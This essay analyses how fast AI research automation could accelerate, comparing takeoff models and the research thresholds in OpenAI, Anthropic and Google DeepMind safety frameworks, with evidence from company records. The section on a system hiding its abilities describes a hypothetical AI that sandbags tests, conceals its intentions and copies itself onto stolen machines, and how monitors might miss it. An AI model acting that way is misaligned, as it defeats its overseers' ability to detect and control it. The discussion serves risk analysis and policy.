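In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated how long this kind of takeoff would take. He measured it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, weighting the tasks by their economic value in 2020. In a companion post of almost the same name, he says the AI at the end could be many systems working together rather than one.

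Davidson measures progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms, so an algorithm that needs half as much computing counts the same as twice the hardware. In his model, larger training runs and better algorithms produce AI that can do more tasks, and people move immediately to the tasks it can't yet do. When AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks, investors notice and spend much more on it. AI also does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the next round of improvements.

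The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20% automation, and on how quickly effective compute grows. Davidson's tentative median for this gap was about 3,000-fold. He expected effective compute to grow about 20-fold a year during the takeoff, which would then last about three years. The takeoff would last six months if the gap were 10-fold and growth were 100-fold a year, and sixteen years if the gap were 100-million-fold and growth were about 3-fold a year.

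None of these results depends on a sudden breakthrough. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, another of Alexander's essays, explains why the later stages go faster than the early ones. Early coding tools speed up research only a little, so they shorten the first stages only slightly. The last stages take much less time because AI is doing most of the research by then. A manager who extrapolated from the early pace would expect several more years when only one might be left.

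Some of Davidson's assumptions make the transition shorter than it might be in practice. Employees need time to learn new work, and a company may leave a task to people for months after AI could do it. The wide range also shows how little anyone knew about the gap. Economists are still working on the underlying question. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) introduces simple models that two METR researchers built with seven other economists. They say they care about recursive self-improvement because they want to forecast AI capabilities, especially whether progress will accelerate. They don't need to identify a system that improves itself to study that question.

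### The whole industry as the thing that improves

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their posts and the transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Hanson accepted that AI would one day improve AI, but he doubted that this would happen mostly inside one project.

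Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about where intelligence comes from. Yudkowsky thought that fairly simple algorithms could outperform the human brain, so a single project could have everything it needed. Hanson thought that ability depends mainly on a large stock of knowledge and tools, which many people build and pass on. If he is right, a project that cuts itself off from others loses most of what would make it capable.

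Yudkowsky and Hanson used two programs by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat as a test case. The first, Eurisko, revised its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky admired it as an early self-improving AI. After Eurisko, Lenat moved on to Cyc, for which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky considered this a waste of Lenat's talent. Hanson defended it because he thought that AI programs learned slowly mainly because they lacked knowledge, and that researchers too often started from scratch instead of pooling their work.

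Language models partly support each man's view. They depend on an enormous stock of human writing, which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. But they learn from that writing through a general training method, without anyone entering facts by hand. A single company can run that method, so the knowledge does not have to be spread among many projects in the way Hanson had in mind.

Hanson expected AI designs to settle on common standards, as other technologies have, so that one project could use another's improvements. A project with a nonstandard private design would then fall behind those that shared. This argument does not depend on Cyc. Most developers also train on chips that other companies design and manufacture, and they read the same published research and hire from the same pool of people. A company can therefore automate its own research and still have to wait for a chipmaker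 that has not automated any of its work.

The industry's pace also matters more to most people outside it than any one developer's pace. A bank that has to protect itself from AI-assisted hacking needs to know how soon attackers will have a model that is good at it, and how long the bank has to repair its systems. Knowing which developer's model got there first helps little, and a slow year at one developer doesn't give the bank more time if two others catch up.

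Faster research does not mean that the rest of the economy will change as quickly. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes a model's improvement from its spread, which court cases, regulation, old computer systems and workplace habits can slow. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI tools are abruptly changing research and engineering jobs, but he does not think this leads to a fast takeoff. He also describes two or perhaps three laboratories consolidating into an oligopoly with the best models and the money to build the next ones. If that continues, an industry-wide average will mostly reflect a few companies, and a sudden change at one of them will matter a great deal.

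### Signs of acceleration

A developer that follows this view can notice acceleration early. In *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson recommended that laboratories track whether software progress is speeding up, test whether AI can complete difficult research tasks alone, and use surveys and randomised trials to measure how much AI helps their staff. Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, a test may leave out the work that slows a project down, and software progress can speed up because a company hired more people or bought more chips. If all three measures rise together, AI is the more likely cause.

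On this view, human involvement is less reassuring than it might seem. Drexler distinguished three things that people do in automated research. They can participate by doing part of the work, guide it by setting goals and judging results, or monitor it for signs of danger. Participation can slow the work down, so competition will tend to remove it. Guidance and monitoring can happen outside the main loop, so Drexler thought research could be fast without sacrificing safety. But if research runs 3.6 times faster, as in the 80% example, the people who monitor it have 3.6 times as much to examine each week. They need more staff or help from AI they can trust, or they have to accept checking less.

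Acceleration of this kind also can't be traced to one dangerous model or one reckless decision. Engineers at a company might approve a thousand small, sensible uses of AI in a year, which together could double the company's pace. Across an industry, every developer could stay below its own limit while the field moved faster than governments or customers could follow.

### A late jump

Yudkowsky's main objection is that small steps in technology can have very large effects. He rejects the idea that an AI with 95% of the technology of a later one would have nearly as much impact. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI techniques, yet it broke the trend in performance at Go. Chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain, but they have made no progress toward building spacecraft.

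Christiano replied that companies select AI for usefulness, whereas evolution had never selected chimpanzees for it. If it had, it might have produced useful animals much earlier. Yudkowsky accepted the difference but thought it missed the point. He argued that a fairly small change in the brain had made physics, chemistry and engineering possible all together, so such changes must be possible, and an AI developer might come across one. He is right that the human case shows such a change can happen, but it doesn't show how likely one is when many companies are searching for every profitable improvement along the way.

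A jump could also come from ordinary automation, when AI takes over the last human tasks. The table uses Amdahl's law to show the overall speed-up for AI working at two different speeds.

| Share of the work that AI does | AI works 10 times faster | AI works 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

Removing the last 1% of human work makes little difference with the slower AI but multiplies the speed by 11 with the faster one. At 80% automation, the two cases look much alike, so a developer that measured only its overall pace could easily miss how much faster it would go without the remaining human work. To find out, it would also have to measure how fast AI does the tasks that are already automated.

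Defenders answer that, even with the faster AI, the last jump comes after plenty of warning. At 99% automation, research already runs 91 times faster, which everyone would notice. This is convincing if the automated share rises over several years, but not if a single new model raises it from 80% to 100%, because then there would be no warning. The table also leaves out time spent waiting for computers and for physical work such as making chips, either of which could keep the actual speed-up far below 1,000.

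The fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities does not depend on a system that rewrites itself. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares guessed that he or Yudkowsky had once confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, such as the one that separated humans from chimpanzees. He thought self-improvement would be harder to start in a huge, opaque model than in a cleanly designed one, and might not matter until after the most dangerous period. A developer could therefore rule out self-modification and still face a sudden jump when it trained its next model.

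### A system that hides what it can do

The other danger is that one system acts against its developers while the research figures look normal. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from the people running it. It does nothing suspicious, because it would probably get caught. A slightly more capable AI that can hide everything no longer has that reason to hold back. A small gain in ability would then change its behaviour completely, and neither a productivity survey nor a benchmark trend would predict the change.

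Yudkowsky's example of how this might happen begins with ordinary research automation. A company uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then has the next version work on improving itself. Excited by the results, the company gives it ten times as much computing power. The resulting system understands that it should conceal its abilities, and it builds a hidden copy of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky offers this as one possibility among many. Even so, a company that had measured research automation carefully would have seen the early steps and could have tightened its controls before the later ones.

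Drexler has a partial answer to the danger of concealment. A developer can give different systems different roles, have some check the others' work for faults, and deny them a shared memory that they could use to build up cooperation. He does not claim that this removes the danger, and he accepts that dangerous agents could emerge fairly easily in a world full of AI services. His method works best when the systems really differ. Copies of one model may share a blind spot or a goal, which would make them poor reviewers of each other's work.

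Testing a single system does not solve the problem either, because an AI that hides its abilities can also deliberately do badly on a test. Drexler's kind of monitoring covers information flow and computing use as well as the quality of the work, so it might catch unauthorised experiments that a test would miss. But it has to catch them while the system is still on the developer's own computers, because the developer's records no longer cover Yudkowsky's hidden copy once it is running on stolen machines.

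## What the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind frameworks say

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each define their thresholds for AI research in a few lines, and they use terms from both pictures, sometimes in the same sentence. Small differences in wording matter because they determine what each company has to measure.

The current frameworks are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, from April 2025; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, from 17 April 2026. Google's framework covers Google DeepMind's models.

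OpenAI may soon replace its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI said this was because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a new model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and still linked to the 2025 framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version since.

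### What each company calls the danger

OpenAI's definition of "AI Self-improvement" covers any ability of an AI system to speed up AI research, "including to increase the system's own capability". The label suggests a system working on itself, but the definition also covers a model that only helps engineers train a different model.

OpenAI explains its concern in similar terms. It tracks a capability only if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The capability must also be measurable, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. For self-improvement, the path OpenAI describes begins with an acceleration in AI capabilities that people would find hard to track. New abilities and risks, including loss of human control over the system, might then appear faster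 than the company's oversight could catch them.

Anthropic calls its threshold "Automated R&D in key domains". These are domains where fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. For now Anthropic assesses only AI research, partly because models are probably strongest there and partly because faster AI research could soon lead to the other dangers. The threshold does not contain the word "self", but Anthropic says in its notes on the July revision that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement". Since a model can meet every condition without changing itself, the self-improvement Anthropic has in mind must happen at least partly through successor models.

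Google labels this capability "Machine Learning R&D" and treats it as something that makes other dangers worse. It warns that, if not properly managed, models with this capability could weaken society's ability to deal with AI risks, including misuse and misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

### Doing the researchers' work

Each company has a threshold for AI that could do the whole job of its researchers. OpenAI calls this the Critical level, which a model reaches when it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". The "i.e." equates recursive self-improvement with fully automated research, but either can happen without the other. A company could automate all of its research and still see progress stall, and AI systems could help build better successors, which do the same in turn, while people still do part of the work.

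OpenAI gives two indicators of the Critical level, and either is enough. The one it calls the leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. This is the closest match in the three frameworks to Good's ultraintelligent machine, because it is a single system that does a scientist's job better than people do. Testers could look for such an agent before release, but OpenAI does not say how far above people it must be, in which parts of research, or at what cost.

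Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Google's equivalent, "ML R&D automation level 1", applies to a model that can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost.

The cost conditions could affect whether a system meets a framework's threshold. Suppose a company's research staff cost $1 billion a year. AI that did their work for $4 billion would meet Anthropic's condition and probably fail Google's. Under OpenAI's wording, the price would not matter. Considering cost makes sense because a company gains little from AI researchers it can barely afford to run. But the price of running a model can fall quickly, so a system that misses the threshold only because it is expensive may cross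 it a few months later without becoming more capable.

The word "any" in Google's threshold is ambiguous. If it means every team, a single team whose work AI cannot do would keep a model below the threshold. If it means at least one, a model could cross the threshold by replacing a small team whose work is unusually routine. Google recommends its highest level of security for models that cross the threshold, because a thief with enough computing power could use a stolen model to quickly develop much more powerful AI. That reasoning fits the "every team" reading.

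These thresholds concern what AI could do, so a company could cross one without dismissing any researchers. They also leave out many people AI development depends on. Anthropic names two kinds of job, and neither covers the people who buy chips, run data centres or decide how much to spend on a training run. A company could meet Anthropic's condition for full replacement and still wait weeks for one of those people to make a decision.

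### Speeding up the work

A model reaches High, OpenAI's lower threshold, when its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. For a company with 1,000 researchers, this would be like hiring 1,000 good engineers without buying more chips. The threshold does not cover how much faster OpenAI's models would then improve.

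With a fixed date, OpenAI can count a long series of modest gains that might each look too small if it compared each year with the one before. But it can't observe its 2024 staff doing 2026 work, so it has to estimate the difference, and METR's doubts about staff estimates at Anthropic would apply here too.

OpenAI's other indicator for the Critical level measures progress directly. The model must cause a one-generation improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and this pace must last for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, shortened to four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and the delay is considerable, because at four weeks per generation the company would have built about three new generations in the first three months.

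A company can reach this pace without automating everything. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 90% of the work of building a model and does it 10 times faster, while people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes about 5.3 times faster. OpenAI's headline for the Critical level is full automation, but a company could meet the level's lagging indicator while people still chose every research direction.

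Anthropic requires a smaller speed-up but sets more conditions. Its threshold is also met if it observes or expects progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" at double the normal rate, and if automating research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Growth in staff, compute or general productivity does not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

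Progress must be twice as fast as the higher of two "normal" rates. The first is the rate Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. The second is the fastest rate it observed before AI contributed significantly, measured over at least three model generations so that one unusually good model does not determine the rate. Suppose the second rate was 1 unit a year. If Anthropic now expects only 0.5 without AI, perhaps because chips have become scarce, the threshold is 2, so an actual rate of 1 falls short even though it is double the expected rate. If Anthropic instead expects 1.5 without AI, because it has bought far more chips, the threshold rises to 3.

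Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026. It reasoned that if other sources of progress keep shrinking as fast as AI makes up for them, one could expect the overall trend to continue without acceleration. This is reasonable as a forecast, but it allows a company to become heavily dependent on AI to do its research without crossing the threshold. If the chip shortage that had been offsetting AI's contribution then ended, progress could accelerate quite suddenly. Fully replacing the research staff with AI would still cross the threshold, whatever the pace of progress. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in a way that anyone can apply, and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

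OpenAI's framework also requires more proof than Anthropic's. OpenAI's requires that the model cause the faster pace, whereas Anthropic's requires only a plausible case that automation accounts for much of it. When several things speed up at once, a plausible case is far easier to make than proof of a cause.

The word "expect" also lets Anthropic act before the acceleration has happened. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and "our overall rate of progress". The wording still leaves room for disagreement about when a company has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed it.

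Google's "ML R&D acceleration level 1" has the shortest definition of the thresholds for pace. It applies to a model whose use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for the historical rates, so it is unclear whether a 30% increase would count. A model reaches the threshold only after its use has sped up progress, however capable it may be in tests.

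Google recommends less security for acceleration than for full automation because it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, "rather than the model alone". If much of the speed comes from the tools and working methods around a model, someone who steals the weights gets only part of it. Google also says that it may judge its position from evidence about its own progress as well as from tests of its models. It would not normally rely on its own use to show how far a capability can go, because outsiders might try harder than its testers. It makes an exception for machine learning research because it does not expect any other group to put in significantly more effort than it does.

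### From 9 to 81

Anthropic explains "double the rate" with an example in a footnote. Suppose that in a normal year a developer trains with 3 times as much compute and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these give an "effective scaleup" of

3 × 3 = 9,

which is growth in effective compute, the measure that Davidson used in his takeoff model. Doubling the rate means making two normal years' progress in one year. Because each year multiplies what the previous one achieved, two years give

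9 × 9 = 81.

Doubling annual growth from 9-fold to 18-fold raises the rate to only about 1.3 times normal, since ln 18 / ln 9 ≈ 1.3. Logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, so their ratio gives the number of normal years of growth that fit into one year.

The 81 has to come from somewhere. AI can improve algorithms within weeks, but compute depends on money, factories and electricity, and may go on growing 3-fold a year. In that case algorithms must supply the rest:

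81 / 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3.

That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one, so the developer has to triple the rate at which its algorithms improve to double the overall rate. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would have to supply the whole 81-fold gain, or four normal years' worth. If compute grew 9-fold, algorithms would need to supply only a 9-fold gain, or two years' worth. If compute grew 27-fold, progress would double with only the usual 3-fold gain from algorithms. Anthropic's condition about automation rules out this last kind of doubling.

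The result also depends on how much of normal progress came from compute in the first place. Call that share c, measured in logarithms. If compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve

(2 − c) / (1 − c)

times as fast as usual. In Anthropic's example c is one half and the answer is 3. If compute had supplied three quarters of normal progress, the answer would be 5. Researchers disagree about this share, so two people could accept Anthropic's threshold and hold very different views of how much AI would have to achieve to cross it.

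Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the rate of progress. Even if doubled productivity made algorithms improve twice as fast as usual, with no time lost waiting for chips, algorithms would gain 9-fold in a year and compute 3-fold. The combined 27-fold gain corresponds to one and a half times the normal rate of progress. A model could therefore contribute as much as a second research staff, which is roughly OpenAI's High level, and still leave the company well short of Anthropic's threshold.

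OpenAI's fivefold pace is much more demanding. On Anthropic's assumptions, five normal years of progress in one would mean an effective scaleup of 9⁵, or 59,049. With compute growing 3-fold, algorithms would have to improve 19,683-fold. That is nine times the usual rate of algorithmic progress, compared with three times for Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI does not measure progress this way, and it requires the pace to last for months rather than a whole year, so these figures are useful only for comparing the two thresholds.

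The table compares all six thresholds.

| Company and label | Unit measured | Baseline | Whose progress counts | What crossing triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI Self-improvement, High | One model's effect on researchers' work | The same researchers in 2024 | OpenAI's staff | Stricter security |
| OpenAI: AI Self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or the time needed for a new model generation | People's ability for the agent; the 2024 pace for the model generation | Not stated; the example uses OpenAI's models | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
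| Anthropic: Automated R&D, by replacement | Whether its models could do all the work of its research staff | The cost of the staff, within a factor of 5 | Anthropic's staff | Security research, full logging of AI development, alignment tests and outside review |
| Anthropic: Automated R&D, by acceleration | Rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities | Both the expected rate and the fastest sustained earlier rate, without significant AI help | Not stated | The same measures |
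| Google: ML R&D acceleration level 1 | Rate of AI progress after people have used the model in development | Historical rates, without dates | Not stated | Security level 3, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google: ML R&D automation level 1 | Whether a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | Roughly the team's total cost | Google's teams | Security level 4, which Google recommends for the whole field, and the same safety case |

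### How the wording moved

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with more emphasis on what a system might do by itself. In April 2025, OpenAI split its "Model Autonomy" category into three. One of these, AI Self-improvement, got its own thresholds. The other two became "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not yet measure against thresholds. They are long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes surviving, making copies, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. OpenAI explained that self-improvement was a distinct risk that needed different tests, and that its accounts of the other dangers were not yet mature enough.

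Anthropic had made a similar change six months earlier. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, contained a threshold for autonomous replication. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic reduced that threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt further testing, and added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development. Version 2.1, from March 2025, divided the new threshold into two levels. AI would reach the lower level by fully automating entry-level research work, and the higher one by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling".

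The lower level proved hard to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Version 3.0 of its framework, a complete rewrite published two weeks later, described the acceleration as fitting two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic chose progress. It called the change a clarification, but by the arithmetic in its later footnote, a company that had only doubled its researchers' productivity would be about halfway to the threshold.

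Google moved partly in the other direction. In version 3.1 it merged machine learning research with misalignment, so one section now covers both the speed of research and the behaviour of a single model. The lowest level in that section concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model can get around basic oversight and work out where and how it is running. Without further measures, Google can no longer rule out that a model at this level would seriously undermine human control. The acceleration and automation thresholds are higher, so a model could reach the lowest level without speeding up research at all.

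The other two companies also cover this danger, but separately from their AI research thresholds. OpenAI has research categories for models that deliberately do badly on tests or undermine their safeguards. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned systems with access to sensitive work. Its most immediate example is an AI used inside an AI company that could manipulate how its successors are trained or the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) treats misalignment as a separate threat model. All three frameworks therefore still cover the concern about controlling a single system, mostly under headings that do not mention self-improvement.

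OpenAI's use of "recursive self-improvement" may be changing as well. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a September 2026 post in which the company says that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". The 2025 framework already uses recursive self-improvement to mean fully automated research, so "fully autonomous" would add little there. The phrase makes more sense if recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), which covers the same proposals, describes it as a process in which AI takes over more and more of the work of developing later generations. If OpenAI carries this usage into the new framework, it will have to decide how much of the work AI must take over before the Critical level applies.

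### Research automation, but whose?

None of the six thresholds requires a system to change its own code, weights or training. All three companies have in effect adopted the research-automation picture, although OpenAI's label suggests the self-improvement picture. They differ in what they hold responsible for the speed-up. OpenAI attributes it to a single model, since both High and Critical begin with what "the model" does. That makes it easy to identify which model needs safeguards, but it fits poorly if five models and a reorganised laboratory together make research five times faster. Anthropic writes about its models in the plural and about the overall rate of progress, which comes closer to measuring the company as a whole. Google goes furthest in this direction with its remark about workflows, though it still assigns the threshold to a model.

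Several thresholds clearly apply only to the company that set them. OpenAI's High level refers to its own researchers, and the replacement thresholds at Anthropic and Google refer to their own staff. It is less clear whether the thresholds for pace are limited in this way. OpenAI gives the step from o1 to o3 only as an example, and its wording would also cover a rival that used an OpenAI model to produce its own new generation in a fifth of the usual time.

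Anthropic changed its wording on this point without announcing it. The yardstick in version 3.0 was AI progress from 2018 to 2024, which must have included other developers' work because Anthropic has existed only since 2021. Version 3.4 refers to the fastest rate that "we've observed", which could mean the rate of progress in Anthropic's own models or in the best models from any developer. It excludes causes such as growth in headcount, which suggests a single company's progress, and the November statement that Zinner quotes also refers to Anthropic's own progress. If the threshold applied to the whole industry, Anthropic could meet it because its competitors had automated their research, even if Claude had contributed nothing.

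Google does not specify whose progress must accelerate or who must have used the model. If a small company used a Gemini model to double its own pace while progress at Google stayed the same, a literal reader could say that the model had accelerated AI development. But Google would probably not notice, because it plans to look at its own progress and does not expect anyone else to try much harder than it does. Applying the framework to the whole industry would require common measures of progress. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's proposals include such measures for progress towards recursive self-improvement, but companies would first have to agree on what to count.

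## Does the speed-up come from the model or from the organisation around it?

Suppose a company gives its researchers a new model, and over the following year its models improve twice as fast as before. The new model may be the cause, but the company probably also bought chips, hired engineers, let each researcher run ten agents instead of one, and built tools to check their work. Anyone who steals or rents the model can speed up too if most of the gain comes from the model, but by far less if most of it comes from the organisation. OpenAI's thresholds attribute the speed-up to a model, whereas Google expects much of it to depend on workflows.

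Researchers can look for the answer by testing one model on research tasks or by studying records of what happened inside a company that uses it.

A test can hold nearly everything except the model fixed, so if two models get the same task, tools and time and one scores higher, the difference comes from the model. But the test doesn't show whether that task was ever what slowed the company down. It can also understate what a model can do, because the testers may give it simpler tools and much less compute than its developer does, or because the model deliberately does badly. And it can overstate what a model can do, because AI is better at work that a computer can grade than at work where nobody knows in advance what a good answer looks like.

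Company records include merged code, logs of what agents did, counts of experiments, staff polls and the benchmark scores of successive models. They cover real work, including its queues and reviews. But a growing company changes its models, staff, chips and habits all at once, so the records rarely show which change caused a speed-up. The company also chooses which records to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient for measuring or forecasting the automation of AI research. Nearly all of that evidence depends on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies.

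### Giving a model a research task

In Anthropic's test with training code, the average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in a year. This is one of the cleaner comparisons between models because Anthropic repeats the test with each release, fixes the goal in advance and requires the faster code to pass the same correctness checks. Hiring and chip purchases cannot explain the rise, although a better scaffold might explain part of it. But the test covers a single step of research, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a real speed-up of training.

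In April 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of human researchers and Claude agents on a whole research project. The question was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored the results on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and roughly $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells.

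The agents worked in parallel and shared their findings. Two people working an ordinary week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Some of the 97% may therefore come from the number of copies and how Anthropic organised them, rather than from the model itself. A run with one agent and 80 hours would have been a fairer comparison with the two researchers and given a better idea of what the model contributes on its own.

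The agents also worked towards a score that people had defined. It is therefore unclear how well they would do on research that no program can grade, where a company depends on its staff to judge which results matter.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI record

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, based on the lines in production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate, 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. Neither share measures speed. With an 80% share, the company could be producing five times as much code as before, if engineers still write as many lines as they used to, or no more than before, if Claude only replaces lines they would have written. The 8-fold rise in code per engineer is better evidence that output grew.

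Anthropic also has a Claude model judge whether coding sessions succeeded. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly completed the user's tasks and needed no correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Better models are the obvious explanation, but over six months people also learn which problems to give Claude and how to describe them. Anthropic acknowledges that changes in workload can also temporarily shift the rates.

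One of those problems shows how hard it is to separate the model's contribution from the organisation's. A routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting after another on the running jobs and found the cause in about two hours, where Anthropic would normally expect two to three days of work. Claude probably found the fault faster than a less capable model would have, but no model could have found it this way at a company that did not give AI access to its cluster.

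The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is meant to cover all of this work with one six-level scale. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. At AL3, AI collaborates, doing large portions of the task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", and a person only supervises. At AL5, it identifies a problem, works out what to do, then develops, tests and deploys a solution with nobody involved. Anthropic reported that 26% of the work in August was at AL4. According to Mint, more than 90% was at AL3 or AL4, so people still closely directed most of Anthropic's research.

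Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from its internal records, rather than having people grade each task by hand. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A model that overrates Claude would inflate the 26%, but the rise from under 1% in February is more trustworthy, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. Even a perfect rating would measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast the work goes. It also wouldn't show whether Claude leads more tasks because it has become more capable or because managers have started letting it.

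OpenAI published its own records on 6 September in *Research acceleration* (2026). It announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Until June, agents at OpenAI had worked fewer hours in total than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work.

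OpenAI measured how often the agents succeed by having an AI classifier sort researchers' tasks by how long a person would need for them, then judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty from January to July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the intern claim, because an intern works under direction, but it means that a person contributed to each of those successes. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these may well include much of the open-ended research, where success is hardest to judge.

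OpenAI also found changes that no model test would detect. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took these problems to agents, and one team ended its sessions and now uses the time for other improvements. When an agent fixes a broken experiment overnight, the researcher doesn't have to wait until morning for help, and a colleague doesn't have to spend time giving it. Agents also do much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs than in January, though high-level planning remains a minimal fraction of what they write.

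OpenAI's spending data offer weak evidence of how much the speed-up depends on the user. When researchers are ranked by their use of agents, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, about twelve times as much. These people work for the same company and can presumably use much the same models, so working habits would matter a great deal if output rose anywhere near in proportion to use. But OpenAI does not compare the output of heavy and light users. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because the best researchers may also be the heaviest users, and OpenAI's "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure.

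The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, rising along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI's compute had grown a great deal since 2025, and researchers with more compute can run more experiments with or without an agent.

### From lines of code to the pace of a company

Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's 8-fold rise in code shows how one record can fit two opposite explanations. His simplest model is

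U = M^β,

where M is the growth in code output, β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the growth in everything they produce. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8. The calculation assumes that AI gives no help outside coding.

Kwa then varied how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as thinking and writing. If it is a poor substitute, researchers should spend less of their week coding as coding gets faster. In one such case, they spend 17% of their time coding, and AI has to make coding about 23 times faster for them to produce 8 times as much code. If extra code is a good substitute, they should spend nearly all their time coding, and AI has to make coding only about 4 times faster to get the same increase in code. Total output rises by a similar amount in both cases, about 2.8-fold in the first and 3.1-fold in the second.

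The estimate of total output is therefore fairly stable, but its cause is uncertain. Anthropic could have a model that is extraordinary at coding but whose effect on output is limited by the rest of the work, or a model that is merely good at coding and that staff have reorganised their work around. As Kwa suggests, Anthropic could narrow this down by measuring how its researchers now divide their time.

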